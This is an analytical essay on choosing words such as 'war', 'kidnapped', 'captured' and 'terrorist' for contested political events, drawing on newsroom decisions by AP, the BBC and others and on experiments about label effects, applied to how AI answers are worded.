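# Choosing words for contested political events in AI answers

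## Why the name given to an event matters

A contested term for an event is one that informed people dispute because it implies a fact, a legal status or a judgement. Examples include "war", "coup", "genocide", "terrorist" and "riot". News organisations have argued over such words for decades, and most large ones have a house style that sets out which words their staff use. The same choice arises whenever someone asks a chatbot or other AI system about a bombing or a change of government, and the companies that build these systems have begun to publish their own rules.

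A single word can convey much of one side's argument about an event. On 3 January 2026, President Donald Trump announced that the US had carried out a "large-scale strike" on Venezuela and had "captured" its president, Nicolás Maduro, and Maduro's wife, Cilia Flores. *Venezuela's PSUV likely to retain de facto control as repression increases* (2026), an analysis from the defence publisher Janes, reports the announcement and keeps Trump's verb in quotation marks. US officials said the couple would face criminal charges in New York, according to Poynter (2026), an American journalism institute. Delcy Rodríguez, who became interim president, called their removal a kidnapping. BBC News' *Venezuelan security forces detain journalists as armed police patrol streets* (2026) referred to the "seizure" of Maduro by US forces.

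US forces took a man from Caracas by force and flew him abroad, and "captured", "seized" and "kidnapped" all fit those physical facts. Armies capture enemy commanders and police capture fugitives, so "captured" suggests that the captors had a legitimate reason to pursue him. "Seized" conveys force and suddenness but leaves mostly open whether the act was justified, since people seize contraband, hostages and power. Kidnapping is a crime, so a writer who uses "kidnapped" is saying that the taking was unlawful, a legal conclusion that needs an argument.

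Trump was, perhaps surprisingly, more accepting of Rodríguez's word than BBC editors were. When asked about it, he replied "It's not a bad term", as Algasgaini reported in the online paper *Daily Reality*. The editors, meanwhile, were telling their staff to avoid it, according to a leaked memo described in Morning Star's *BBC bosses slammed for ordering journalists to deny Maduro was 'kidnapped'* (2026). Neither Trump's indifference nor the BBC's caution determines whether the operation was lawful or was legally a kidnapping.

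### Four kinds of dispute

Arguments over what to call an event can be about at least four separate things: what happened, whether it reached some threshold, what legal status follows, and who is to blame. Different evidence settles each question, so it helps to identify which are in dispute before choosing a word.

People often disagree about what happened. On 1 June 2018, Israeli fire killed Razan al-Najjar, a 21-year-old Palestinian paramedic, during demonstrations along the Gaza border. Krebs (2020) recounts in *Law wars* that an intense debate followed over whether soldiers had targeted her deliberately, and that many fact-finding efforts failed to settle it. An answer can safely say she was "killed", but "murdered" would assume the fact in dispute. Krebs adds that investigators of the border protests concentrated so heavily on legal conclusions that they left basic facts, such as the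 range of the fire and the protesters' distance from the fence, largely unexplored.

A UN report of January 2005 found that crimes against humanity had occurred in Darfur, in western Sudan, but that the evidence could not support a charge of genocide, according to openDemocracy's *Naming crimes*. The US government had already called it genocide. Both accepted that there had been killing on a vast scale, but they disagreed over whether it met the definition of genocide, which requires intent to destroy a group.

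The dispute over the Venezuela raid is about legal status. Even if everyone agreed on every detail of the raid, they could still disagree about whether Maduro is an ordinary criminal defendant or a sitting head of state, whom foreign courts cannot normally try. The US had refused to recognise him as president since 2019. The nouns used for Maduro partly reflect this dispute. Janes wrote "Venezuelan President" and BBC News wrote "Venezuelan leader". Either choice may be just habit, but a reader looking for a position will see one in it.

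The name given to an event can also assign blame, even when the facts are no longer in doubt. In 1921, white crowds in Tulsa, Oklahoma, attacked the city's Black district and burned much of it down. People called this the Tulsa Race Riot until 2018, when a state commission changed "Riot" to "Massacre" (Durham, Rosen and Gronlund, 2024, *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*). "Riot" suggests that both groups share the blame or that Black residents started the violence, while "Massacre" puts the blame on the attackers.

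Many current arguments over what to call an event mix the question of whether it meets a threshold with the question of who is to blame. For the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, a UMass Amherst poll found that 80% of Republicans described the events as a "protest", while 68% of Democrats called those who took part "insurrectionists". "Insurrection" concerns the threshold and "protest" concerns blame, so the two groups were partly answering different questions. Many people also accept more than one word. In UMass Amherst (2023), a poll of 1,000 people two years after the attack, 55% accepted "riot", 49% "protest" and 41% "insurrection", which adds up to well over 100%.

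The charge of genocide in Gaza is harder still. In September 2025, the Boston public broadcaster GBH reported in *A question of intent* that a growing number of experts used the word and that Israel strongly rejected it. The argument is partly about facts, partly about intent, and a good deal about blame. People can therefore accept or reject the label whether or not they believe the full death toll.

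### Asserting a word and reporting it

A writer can assert a contested term in their own voice, as Poynter did in saying that the US had "captured" Maduro and as BBC News did with "seizure", or use attribution, which means saying who uses the word or makes the claim without asserting it. In a single passage, GBH reported that nearly 1,200 people were killed in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 "according to Israeli officials", and that more than 64,000 had been killed in Gaza since then "according to Gaza health authorities". Readers who doubt either figure can see which source to check.

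If a writer attributes every claim, readers cannot tell which are settled and which are disputed. Putting a single word such as "captured" in quotation marks can also read as a sneer, and some readers take it as an accusation that the word is false.

A loaded term conveys approval or blame beyond the facts it reports. "Terrorism" is the standard example, and people on every side stretch it to condemn acts that don't meet its definition. *Is terrorism necessarily violent?* (Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter, 2023) collects cases in which people applied the word to nonviolent acts. Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, called a commercial boycott "economic terrorism". Local politicians in Canada said the same of demonstrators who blocked a road over COVID-19 rules. Russia denounced foreign rumours as "information terrorism", and critics accused Missouri's attorney general of "litigation terror".

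A loaded word can also be correct. "Massacre" condemns, but it is also the ordinary English word for killing many people who cannot defend themselves. Replacing every such word with "event" or "incident" also slants the account, because it hides something the evidence supports.

False balance is the error of presenting a settled matter as open, or a weak view as equally well supported as a strong one. After January 2005, a writer could fairly say that experts disagreed about whether the atrocities in Darfur were genocide. But writing that "some believe atrocities took place" would have been false balance, because the UN report that doubted the genocide charge also found crimes against humanity. Evasion is the error of withholding a fact or conclusion that the evidence supports because the subject is sensitive. It would be evasive to tell someone who asks about Darfur only that it is a painful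 topic with many perspectives.

### Whether labels change what readers think

Editors and campaigners mostly assume that these choices matter. The experiments partly support them, but the effects vary more than you would expect from newsroom arguments.

Huff and Kertzer (2017) showed 1,400 American adults summaries of violent incidents, randomly varying the tactic, casualties, target, perpetrator and motive, and asked whether each incident was terrorism. Tactics mattered more than deaths, and respondents were more likely to apply the word to a bombing that killed nobody than to a shooting that killed two. Whether the target was civilian or military, which is central to many legal definitions, made little difference. Huff and Kertzer then used the results to predict how the public would classify an attack like the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas under several plausible descriptions. With no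 clear motive given, the predicted chance that a person would call it terrorism was 48%. Mentioning a history of mental illness lowered the chance to 35%. Giving a policy goal and leaving out mental illness raised it to 66%, and also describing the attacker as Muslim raised it to 73%.

So a writer who never uses the word "terrorism" can still lead most readers to see an event as terrorism, or not to, by selecting details. But the study only measures what makes people apply the label, not the effects of applying it.

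Studies of unrest have found similar results. In an experiment, Simmons (2017) found that Americans chose "riot" over "protest" more often as the violence increased. Contrary to Simmons's expectation, the race of the participants had no effect. In survey experiments in Israel and the US, Edwards and Arnon found that a described threat of harm had the largest effect on whether respondents saw a protest as violent and supported repressing it. Respondents did not see social out-groups as more violent, but still favoured repressing them.

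Other researchers have kept the facts the same and changed only the label. In *What Does the “Terrorist” Label Really Do?*, Baele, Sterck and colleagues (2017) gave 481 people one of three press articles about the same street shooting, which differed only in whether they called the gunman a "terrorist", a "shooter" or an "Islamist". They describe the effects of "terrorist" and "Islamist" on how readers saw the security situation and which policies they preferred as "very strong". *The terror of ‘terrorists’* reports that the word "terrorist" made people less willing to negotiate with a group or understand its grievances, and more willing to permit violence against it. In a January 2020 survey experiment, the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan gave 1,012 people a story about a fictional shooting, labelled a "hate crime", a "terrorist attack" or a "mass shooting", and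 found that emotional responses varied with the label.

Less conspicuous words may have a similar effect. Dunn, Moore and Nosek examined 62 articles on violence in Iraq from 12 American newspapers. According to UBC (2005), the university where Dunn taught, reporters tended to use words like "forces", "strategy" and "campaign" for the US and its allies, and "attackers", "blast" and "plot" for their opponents. The researchers then wrote two versions of an article about an ambiguous act of violence, one in each vocabulary, and tested them on 85 people. Readers of the first version tended to see the act as legitimate and necessary, while readers of the second were more likely to hold terrorists responsible. In a further test with 111 people, readers of the second version more often misremembered seeing "terrorist" and "suicide bomber" in the text. UBC's announcement doesn't include the size of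 these effects, and because the versions differed in a whole set of words, the study cannot isolate the effect of any single word.

The measured effects tend to be modest. Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter surveyed 2,005 Israeli Jews in May 2022. Each respondent read one sentence in which Israeli leaders condemned a Palestinian action, either violence or one of three nonviolent acts (a boycott campaign, petitions to the court in The Hague, illegal building). Half the versions added a label such as "economic terrorism". Among people who read about a nonviolent act, the label raised agreement that it was terrorism from 6.4 to 6.8 on a ten-point scale. This average effect is fragile. In the study's supplement, Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter calculate that a true effect of 0.3 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time in a sample of this design.

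Centrists shifted more than the average. Their score rose from 6.1 to 6.9, and the estimated chance that a centrist would strongly support using force against the action rose from 38% to 53%. People on the left and right moved much less. A smaller American version of the experiment, with Iran as the adversary, also found the strongest effects among people in the middle. This is plausible, since people with a settled view of a conflict have little need to take cues from the word used to describe an event.

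The label had an effect even though it was in a sense the leaders' own, since every version of the sentence reported what leaders had condemned. The grammar may be one reason. "Leaders condemned Palestinian economic terrorism" takes for granted that such terrorism exists, whereas "leaders condemned the boycott as economic terrorism" presents this as the leaders' claim. The experiment did not compare the two forms. *Message or Messenger?*, a survey experiment on environmental protest in China, found that labelling protesters as violent criminals raised support for repression, and that it made no difference whether the label came from the regime or from a nongovernmental source. Readers may remember the word and give little weight to who used it.

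A severe label can also make readers less receptive to the facts. In a 2017 survey experiment with a representative sample of 2,000 Jewish Israelis, Krebs tested legal descriptions of wartime actions by Israeli forces. Calling the actions "war crimes" made respondents significantly less willing to believe information about Palestinian casualties, and produced anger rather than empathy. Krebs argues that people reject information that threatens what they believe about their own side. This suggests that the strongest accurate word is not always the most informative. Writers need not drop a justified legal conclusion because some readers will dislike it, but they have reason to state the casualties first, separately from the label.

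Some labels have had almost no effect on public opinion. Both sides in the Darfur debate believed that American opinion depended on the word "genocide", but OpenGlobalRights' *Naming crimes* points out that there was virtually no evidence for this. In later survey experiments, the word did not significantly increase Americans' support for intervention or change their moral judgement of victims or perpetrators. The effects of labels also vary outside violent conflict. *Has the “M” word been framed?*, a study of "marijuana" and "cannabis", notes that Americans support "assistance to the poor" far more than "welfare", but that calling an inheritance tax a "death tax" instead of an "estate tax" did not change support for cutting it.

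The Tulsa study is the most instructive of the mixed results. Durham and colleagues gave 306 people, students in Oklahoma and members of the public in the UK, an 827-word factual summary of the events of 1921. The versions differed only in whether they used "Riot", "Massacre" or "Event", which appeared nine times. Participants then rated each group's responsibility on seven-point scales. The label made no significant difference to how they judged white Tulsans, but its effect on how they judged Black Tulsans depended on what they already knew. People who had heard of the events before blamed Black Tulsans more when they read "Riot", as one would expect. People who hadn't blamed them more when they read "Massacre", the opposite of what the commission intended by renaming the event. Prior knowledge mattered more than the label. On several questions, people without it rated Black Tulsans nearly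 a full point more responsible. The unexpected subgroup result deserves some suspicion until someone repeats it. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that using the right name can make up for not knowing what happened.

Broader framing also has small effects. One experiment in *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* described a police officer shooting a civilian and presented either the officer or the civilian as the victim. Average support for the civilian was 3.78 when the text framed him as the victim and 3.24 when it framed the officer as the victim. The framing accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores.

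These results make it unlikely that one word will change a committed reader's mind. A label is more likely to influence people without a firm view when it fits the event only loosely, and the facts a writer selects may matter more than the label.

### How an AI answer differs from a news report

These experiments used press articles, short summaries and survey sentences, not answers from an AI system. Applying the results to a chatbot therefore takes some inference, and the effects could be larger or smaller because a chatbot's situation differs from a newspaper's.

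The most obvious difference between a chatbot and a newspaper is that the chatbot's reader writes first. People who ask "Why did the US kidnap Maduro?" and "How did US forces capture Maduro?" want overlapping facts, and a newspaper prints one headline for both. A chatbot that copies each person's verb will tell one of them, in its own voice, that the US kidnapped Maduro and tell the other that the US captured him. Correcting the verb every time is no better, because a person who wanted a date gets a lecture. The Israeli experiment suggests that copying would hardly change the views of someone who wrote "kidnap" out of conviction, but that someone who picked the word up from a headline that morning, and has no view yet, may take its repetition as confirmation.

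An AI system also answers readers from many countries, usually without knowing what they have heard of or what will offend them, whereas a national broadcaster has a rough idea of both. In the Tulsa study, 74% of the Oklahoma students already knew of the events, compared with 27% of the British participants, and the same label affected informed and uninformed readers differently. Readers on opposite sides of a war may also disagree about whether a legal label is a slander or the mildest acceptable description.

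The BBC's memo on Venezuela came out of a news meeting, where people who knew the story could argue about it. Nobody holds such a meeting before a chatbot answers its first question about a raid, so the chatbot relies on general rules that its developer wrote before the event and whatever it finds in a search. Huff and Kertzer observe that the details people rely on most in deciding what is terrorism, motive above all, are often unavailable for days or weeks. A newspaper that got the motive wrong can amend the article and print a correction, but someone given the same wrong motive by a chatbot on the first evening will probably never hear that it was wrong once they have closed the chat.

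Finally, a model can repeat the same choice of word across a very large number of conversations. Someone who reads both Janes and Poynter can notice that one put "captured" in quotation marks and the other did not, but a model gives its default word to everyone who asks, with no rival version beside it. A shift of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale is trivial in one reader, but if the effect carries over to chatbots at all, the same shift in the same direction among millions of people matters. A model may also have the opposite fault, saying "seized" in one conversation and "kidnapped" in the next for no good reason. Each user sees only one of these words, so the inconsistency shows up only when someone tests many answers side by side.

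One advantage of a chatbot over print is that a reader can ask why an answer used "seized" rather than "kidnapped" and get the reason in the next reply.

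## Deciding when to call fighting a war

On 2 March 2026, two days after the US and Israel began bombing Iran, the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, announced that it was calling the strikes and Iran's retaliation a "war". *How AP decided to describe joint U.S.-Israeli strikes on Iran* (2026) sets out what its editors considered. The article is short and leaves several steps unexplained, but it lets outsiders check some of the reasoning, whereas newspaper readers usually have to guess why an editor chose a particular word. The decision matters well beyond AP because many other outlets publish its work.

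### How AP's words reach other outlets

A wire service, or news agency, reports the news mainly for other news organisations, which pay to publish its text, photographs and video, often unchanged. AP's explanation of its use of "war" spread this way. An updated version, *How the AP decided to call fighting in the Middle East* (2026), ran in Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, and on iNFOnews, a Canadian local news site. The same text appeared on the website of AM 920 The Answer, an American talk-radio station whose schedule includes a show by the editor-in-chief of Breitbart News. Other outlets also republish AP's ordinary news reports. On 8 March the business magazine Fortune published *Pentagon says 7th U.S. service member has died in Mideast war* (2026) under that headline, which AP had supplied.

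AP said in a 2025 legal complaint that it has an audience of four billion people a day, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *AP reporters barred from White House events over editorial style policy* (2025). AP had good reason to choose a large figure, and this one presumably includes people who have never knowingly read an AP story.

The agency also publishes its house style as the AP Stylebook, which many journalists and other writers follow even when they aren't using AP's reporting. PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules Around the Iran War, Tax Season, Golf and More* summarized the guidance about Iran. According to that summary, writers could also use "conflict" and "attacks", so AP allowed "war" but didn't require it in every sentence.

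This copying can mislead an AI system that searches the web before it answers. If ten sites call some fighting a war, editors may seem to agree widely even though nine of the sites reprinted one agency's report. Counting sites is a poor measure of agreement unless the system also checks who wrote the text. AP's wording may also reach models more directly, since Poynter noted in August 2023 that AP had recently announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

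### What AP considered

AP's explanation begins with Merriam-Webster, which defines war as a "state of usually open and declared armed hostile conflict between states or ..." and, much more loosely, as "a state of hostility, conflict, or antagonism". None of the three countries had officially declared war, but AP judged that the fighting met the definition anyway, as the word "usually" allows.

AP cannot have relied much on the dictionary, since the looser meaning of "war" would also cover a bitter divorce. It relied mainly on what it called the "scope and intensity" of the fighting. By then, the US and Israel had attacked key military targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, along with other members of the government. Iran had launched missiles and drones at Israel and at several Gulf Arab states that host American forces.

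AP wrote that the American and Israeli attacks met the criteria for a war when "combined with Iran's retaliation". AP would hesitate to use the word if one side struck and nothing more happened, or if a conflict began but didn't escalate. If journalists called such episodes wars, it argued, the word would lose some of its importance, and people might not grasp the significance of a real war when one broke out.

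AP offered no evidence for this claim about readers. The experiments on labels like "terrorist" mostly tested the effect of reading a word once or a few times, so they provide little evidence about whether years of overuse weaken a word's effect. A simpler argument for the same policy is that most people who read that two countries are at war will expect the fighting to continue, and after a single night of air strikes they may well be wrong.

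AP also cited destruction and casualties, which it considered "enough" to justify the word, but it didn't give a death toll or a minimum number of deaths. Finally, it noted that President Trump had called the conflict a "war."

Along with these facts, AP included a forecast that the killing of Khamenei and Trump's calls for the overthrow of the Islamic Republic could lead to a prolonged conflict across the Middle East. The forecast fits awkwardly with AP's answer to the question of whether its guidance might change. AP said that the fighting had already reached the level of war "no matter what happens next", and that if it ended soon, AP would continue to say that the countries had been at war. If so, the use of the word "war" depends on what had happened by 2 March, and AP didn't need the forecast.

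The rule about a quick end is sensible, because a ceasefire doesn't change whether the countries were at war before it. An answer written after the fighting stops may need to change tense, but it doesn't need a different word for the fighting.

AP writes "war" in lower case here because it capitalises the word only in a formal name, and this conflict had none. Lower case also shows that "war" is a description, which a reader can question. A capital letter would suggest that historians or governments had already agreed on a name, as with "World War II", which people use whatever they think of the conflict.

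### From "war" to "Iran war"

AP's original explanation, published on 2 March, used only the word "war". An updated version introduced "Iran war", and a copy of it is timestamped 10:26 pm UTC the same day. AP said it chose the longer phrase because the conflict "has been centered on Iran, even as other parties are drawn in".

Adding a country's name to "war" means choosing which parties to mention. AP called earlier conflicts the "Russia-Ukraine war" and the "Israel-Hamas war", which name both sides. "Iran war" names only the country that the US and Israel attacked. The phrase is short enough for a headline, and Americans have often named wars after the place where their forces fought, as with Vietnam and Iraq. But someone who knew nothing else about the conflict could easily conclude that Iran had started it.

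Longer names have their own problems. "US-Israeli war on Iran" makes it clear who attacked first, but some readers will hear blame in "on". "The war between Iran and the US and Israel" names all three countries but is too long to repeat throughout an answer. "Iran war" works well enough as shorthand after an ordinary sentence explaining who struck whom and when. AP's own journalists did not keep strictly to "Iran war". The report that Fortune ran on 8 March had "Mideast war" in its headline, and AP stories carried by the American broadcaster PBS in June, after an April ceasefire, referred both to "the war" and to "the Middle East conflict".

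### The earlier decisions

AP had made the same kind of decision about at least three other conflicts since 2022, for similar but not identical reasons.

| Conflict | When AP chose "war" | Reasons AP gave |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine, 2022 | Days or weeks after the fighting began | Casualties, intensity, each party's involvement, what each country called the conflict |
| Israel and Hamas, 2023 | Third day | Widespread and continuing military operations; AP later listed the same factors as for Ukraine |
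| Israel and Iran, 2025 | About a week after the first strikes | Scope, intensity and duration of military activity on both sides |
| The US and Israel against Iran, 2026 | Third day | Scope, intensity, retaliation, destruction and casualties, Trump's own use of "war" |

John Daniszewski, then AP's vice president for standards, explained the Hamas decision to a journalist quoted in iMEdD Lab's *Word choice matters, especially when covering a war*. He mentioned that operations in Israel and Gaza were "now in their third day". Associated Press' *How the AP decided to refer to the conflict* (2025), about Israel and Iran, also mentions duration, but AP did not include it among the reasons it gave in March 2026. Longer fighting therefore seems to strengthen the case for "war", but AP does not seem to require a minimum duration.

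AP also quietly improved its account of what falls short of war. In June 2025 its example was a conflict that "bubbles up and then ends quickly", yet AP promised in the same article to keep using "war" for the Israel-Iran fighting even if that ended soon. A reader could fairly ask why a quick end counted against the word in the example but not in the Israel-Iran case. By March 2026 the example had become a conflict that starts but doesn't escalate, which removes most of the difficulty. AP also kept its promise, describing the 2025 fighting in its 2026 article as a war that lasted 12 days.

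The hardest judgement in the series concerned the US, whose aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear facilities during those 12 days. In a note added to its explanation, in a version carried by Newsday, AP wrote that the US had "intervened in the war" but that AP was not saying the US and Iran were at war.

AP did not explain the distinction. It follows from the policy on one-sided attacks if AP treated the US and Iran as a separate pair, because there was one American operation and no sustained exchange between them. If AP looked at the war as a whole, the distinction is harder to defend, because a country that bombs one side in a war would ordinarily count as taking part in it. For an answer about June 2025, the safest wording is probably the plain statement that the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites during the war between Israel and Iran, which is accurate on either view.

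AP acknowledged in June 2025 that some other news organisations were still using "conflict" or "fighting" rather than "war" for what Israel and Iran were doing.

### Testing the method

March 2026 was an easy case for AP's criteria. The governments of two countries had killed the leader of a third, which was firing missiles across the region, and the American president was calling it a war. Almost any reasonable method would have supported using the word. The weaknesses of AP's method are easier to see when its criteria conflict.

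The dictionary definition is the weakest part of the argument for using "war". Hamas is not a state, so the Israel-Hamas war does not clearly fit a definition that requires conflict "between states or nations". It fits the looser meaning, but so does almost any other conflict. Editors can use a dictionary to check that they are using a word normally, but not to decide how much fighting makes a war. A model that justified "war" by quoting Merriam-Webster would sound authoritative without addressing that threshold, which is the only part of the question in dispute.

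The emphasis on retaliation creates a different problem, since it makes the word "war" depend partly on whether the country under attack can hit back. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting words* quotes George Orwell on governments that bomb defenceless villages from the air, drive out the inhabitants and call it "pacification". The villagers in that passage don't retaliate. AP's policy might still allow "war" for a long campaign of this sort, because its example of a one-sided attack is one that happens "without further action", and months of bombing are further action. But AP has not said so. The raid that removed Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela is a more ordinary case for the policy. A single operation that brings no sustained counterattack would not count as a war under AP's criteria, and "raid" and "strikes" describe it more exactly.

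The most troubling of AP's criteria is what governments call a conflict, because governments choose such words for their effect. One leader may avoid "war" to reassure the public or keep the legislature out of the decision, and another may use it early to rally support. CJR's article argues that war reporting should counteract official euphemisms, which is difficult for an editor who treats them as evidence of whether the fighting is a war.

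AP called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war even though Russia called it a "special military operation". An official's choice of word can still be informative when it goes against that official's interests. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so a president who starts one without asking Congress has some reason to call it something else. Trump's use of "war" was therefore better evidence than a denial would have been.

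Even so, AP could have reached the same conclusion from the missiles and the deaths, without using Trump's wording as a criterion. It didn't say how much weight it gave the president's word, or what it would have done if he had insisted on "operation". An AI system would do better to decide whether to say "war" from the fighting alone, and then report what each government calls it. If a government later changes its term, only the sentence reporting that term has to change.

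The legal threshold is much lower than AP's. Any resort to armed force between states is an international armed conflict in law, so international humanitarian law may still apply to fighting that AP declines to call a war.

### The published rules of Reuters and AFP

Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP), AP's main international rivals, have both published rules for their journalists. Reuters put its complete Handbook of Journalism online in 2009, with an A–Z style guide of 2,213 entries, according to The Baron's *Reuters' complete Handbook of Journalism goes online* (2009). A later copy, Reuters (2015), opens by requiring that everything Reuters journalists do be "independent, free from bias and executed with the utmost integrity".

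AFP (2018) similarly expects its journalists to provide "accurate, balanced and impartial news coverage", to correct errors quickly and openly, and to speak with an independent voice. The full document setting out these principles runs to 30 pages and includes recommendations on covering conflicts and elections, according to Bizcommunity, a business news site.

These principles rule out bad reasons for choosing a word, such as writing "war" to please one government or "operation" to please another, but they don't specify how much fighting makes a war. Two impartial journalists could have applied them to the American bombing of June 2025 and disagreed about whether the US was then at war with Iran. One of them might even have chosen "conflict", the milder word, in an effort to be "balanced", although understating a war misleads readers too.

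AP's criteria come much closer than the principles to deciding a particular case. AP also publishes them with the facts it relied on, so readers can object to one step without rejecting the rest. The principles are still a useful check on the criteria. To be independent, an agency should report what a government calls its own bombing but treat that as only weak evidence of what the bombing is.

Anyone writing a policy for a model needs both, as well as a way to revise particular decisions quickly. AP says it makes its decisions about "war" in real time and keeps watching for reasons to change them. Anna Jo Bratton, who edits the Stylebook, told Poynter in September 2025 that breaking news was driving changes to its guidance.

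### What a naming decision can cost

Trump was already calling the fighting with Iran a "war", so AP's decision to use the word did not put it in obvious conflict with the White House. Its decision about two place names a year earlier had led to a conflict.

On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" and the Alaskan mountain Denali "Mount McKinley". AP accepted the change to the mountain but not the one to the gulf. According to Poynter's summary, AP reasoned that Trump had the authority to rename the mountain, but that the gulf's name was global. AP added that the gulf had been called the Gulf of Mexico for more than 400 years and that a worldwide audience had to be able to recognise place names. AP said it would use the original name and acknowledge the one Trump had chosen.

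A government can decide the official name of a mountain on its own territory, but it can't decide whether fighting amounts to a war, because "war" describes what is happening. AP's deference to the government on the name Mount McKinley is therefore no precedent for deferring to officials about a conflict.

On 11 February 2025 the White House told AP that it would lose access to an Oval Office event unless it adopted "Gulf of America", and then kept its reporter out. Three days later officials barred AP indefinitely from the Oval Office and Air Force One. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, described the new name as a fact and spoke of holding "lies" accountable. According to AP's complaint, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote in an email that the White House targeted AP because its Stylebook "is used by many as a standard for writing and editing". A company that sets the default wording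 of a chatbot used by millions of people also influences how others write, so it should probably expect similar pressure.

AP sued, and on 8 April Judge Trevor McFadden ordered the White House to restore its access, ruling that officials who admit some journalists cannot exclude others for their viewpoints. A week later the White House ended the guaranteed place for wire services in the press pool, the small group of journalists who follow the president on behalf of the rest. Reuters and Bloomberg had shared that place with AP, so they lost it too.

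On 6 June the appeals court suspended most of McFadden's order, though AP kept its right of access to the larger East Room (D.C. Circuit, *Associated Press v. Budowich*, 2025). Two of the three judges thought the White House could choose whom to admit to spaces such as the Oval Office, even by viewpoint. The third, Cornelia Pillard, dissented, calling this an unsupported exception to the First Amendment. The full court left the suspension in place on 22 July, according to *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2025). AP's brief (Associated Press, 2025) lists oral argument for 24 November 2025, and a year later the appeal was still pending.

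*Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access* (Schroeder, 2026) recounts that the White House barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from its grounds in September 2026, and that a different judge, Timothy Kelly, ordered it to let them back in while their case proceeds. That case is about the passes that admit journalists to the White House at all. The White House had said that AP's journalists would keep theirs, so Kelly's order doesn't decide whether officials may shut a news agency out of the Oval Office for writing "Gulf of Mexico".

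## Deciding which words to use and which to attribute

AP used "war" in its own voice. But its reporters normally call an event a terrorist attack only when quoting someone else, according to AP's *After criticism, Canada's CBC changes policy that said not to label 9/11* (2026). Public broadcasters similarly assert some contested terms, attribute others and avoid a few. In 2026, the BBC's rule on "kidnapped" and the CBC's rule on "terrorist" caused public rows.

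### What binds a public broadcaster

The BBC gets most of its income from a licence fee, which British households must pay if they watch live television. It has a duty to report accurately and impartially, and it decides its own editorial policy, as Angela Richardson (2023), then a Conservative MP, explained in a letter to constituents. CBC received more than $1.5 billion from Canadian taxpayers in 2025–26, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CBC tells staff to avoid calling 9/11 a terrorist attack*.

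Loaded terms are more awkward for a public broadcaster than for a newspaper. Someone who dislikes a newspaper's vocabulary can buy a different paper, but a viewer who thinks the BBC has taken the wrong side in a war still has to pay the licence fee.

When the BBC revised its editorial guidelines in 2025, it moved impartiality ahead of accuracy, as Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported. The new order took effect on 1 September. It suggests that editors worry most about being accused of bias, though it doesn't mean they may publish an error for the sake of balance.

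Viewers who object to a word have to complain to the BBC first, and Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, can normally consider the complaint only after the BBC has reached a final decision. The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit publishes rulings, sometimes about a single phrase. Pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian groups have both accused the BBC of bias over Gaza, according to Arab News' *BBC criticizes news presenter for calling Hamas a ‘terror group’* (2025). A badly chosen word can annoy both sides, so criticism from both doesn't show that editors have got it about right.

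Chatbot companies have no comparable duty, and a customer who dislikes one model's wording can switch to another. But their users, like the BBC's audience, hold every view of a conflict, so the broadcasters' reasons are worth examining even where their obligations don't apply.

### The BBC memo on Nicolás Maduro

On 5 January 2026, two days after US forces took Maduro from Caracas, the British journalist Owen Jones posted on X what he described as a message from the BBC's news editor to staff. Harici's *BBC instructs staff to avoid using the term ‘kidnapped’ regarding Maduro*, from a Turkish news site, gives all three of its instructions:

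- Attribute "captured" to the US, for example by writing that the US had announced Maduro's capture.
- Use "seized" in the BBC's own reporting, where appropriate.
- Avoid "kidnapped".

Everything public about the memo comes from Jones. The BBC did not respond when Morning Star asked it to confirm the document, and doesn't appear to have commented since. BBC News used the word "seizure" in its reporting, which is consistent with the memo but doesn't prove it genuine.

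Some retellings dropped the attribution. Morning Star presented "captured" as the word to use for the US operation. RT (2026), a Russian state outlet, listed "seized" and "captured" together as acceptable terms. Readers of either account could easily conclude that the BBC had adopted the US government's verb, but in the fuller version, the BBC told staff to attribute it to the US.

The outlets covering the row didn't agree on a word either. Harici wrote of Maduro's "capture" and Algasgaini of his "arrest", while RT wrote "abduction" in one paragraph and "apprehended" in the next. The memo's stated aim was clarity and consistency, which is understandable when usage varies this much.

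RT reported that Jones called "seized" a euphemism at best. But the word doesn't hide the use of force. It does leave open whether the operation was legal, which is a problem only if the rest of the report also leaves this open.

Shupak (2026), writing for the American media-criticism group Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting (FAIR), quotes Maggie Gardner, a law professor at Cornell, who argues that under customary international law a state may enforce its laws on another state's territory only with that state's consent. Venezuela had not consented, so Shupak concludes that the US was breaking the law rather than enforcing it, and that "captured" and "arrested" mislead.

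Gardner's argument is serious, but it also shows why "kidnapped" is a poor substitute for an explanation. The word could mean that the US violated Venezuela's sovereignty, that individual soldiers committed a crime, or only that the speaker is outraged. A writer can instead state the fact Gardner's argument depends on, "US forces seized Maduro, and Venezuela had not consented to the operation", and then report what lawyers conclude from it. The best argument for the BBC's rule is that it keeps a disputed legal conclusion out of the verb, so that the writer can discuss it properly in a separate sentence.

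Andrew Chang, a CBC anchor whom Shupak quotes, suggested on air that "abduction" might be more neutral than "kidnap". Shupak treats the two words as synonyms for taking someone unlawfully and by force. If many people understand them that way, replacing "kidnap" with "abduction" won't make an answer more neutral.

Critics also emphasised Trump's comment that "kidnapping" was "not a bad term". A spokeswoman for the campaign group Stop the War told Morning Star that, since Trump had accepted the word, BBC managers must be terrified of offending him. This suspicion came after the BBC had apologised to Trump in November 2025 for a misleading edit of a speech, and its director-general and head of news had resigned. Sexton (2025) reported in *BBC apologizes to Trump over documentary edit* that Trump was threatening to sue for $1 billion.

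The memo is weak evidence that the editors feared the White House. Editors who wanted to please it could have let staff write "captured" without attribution, as many American journalists did. They also had little reason to protect Trump from a word he had just called "alright". But Trump's remark doesn't show that "kidnapped" was correct. He was shrugging off Delcy Rodríguez's word in front of reporters, while his government called the operation an arrest and was prosecuting Maduro in New York.

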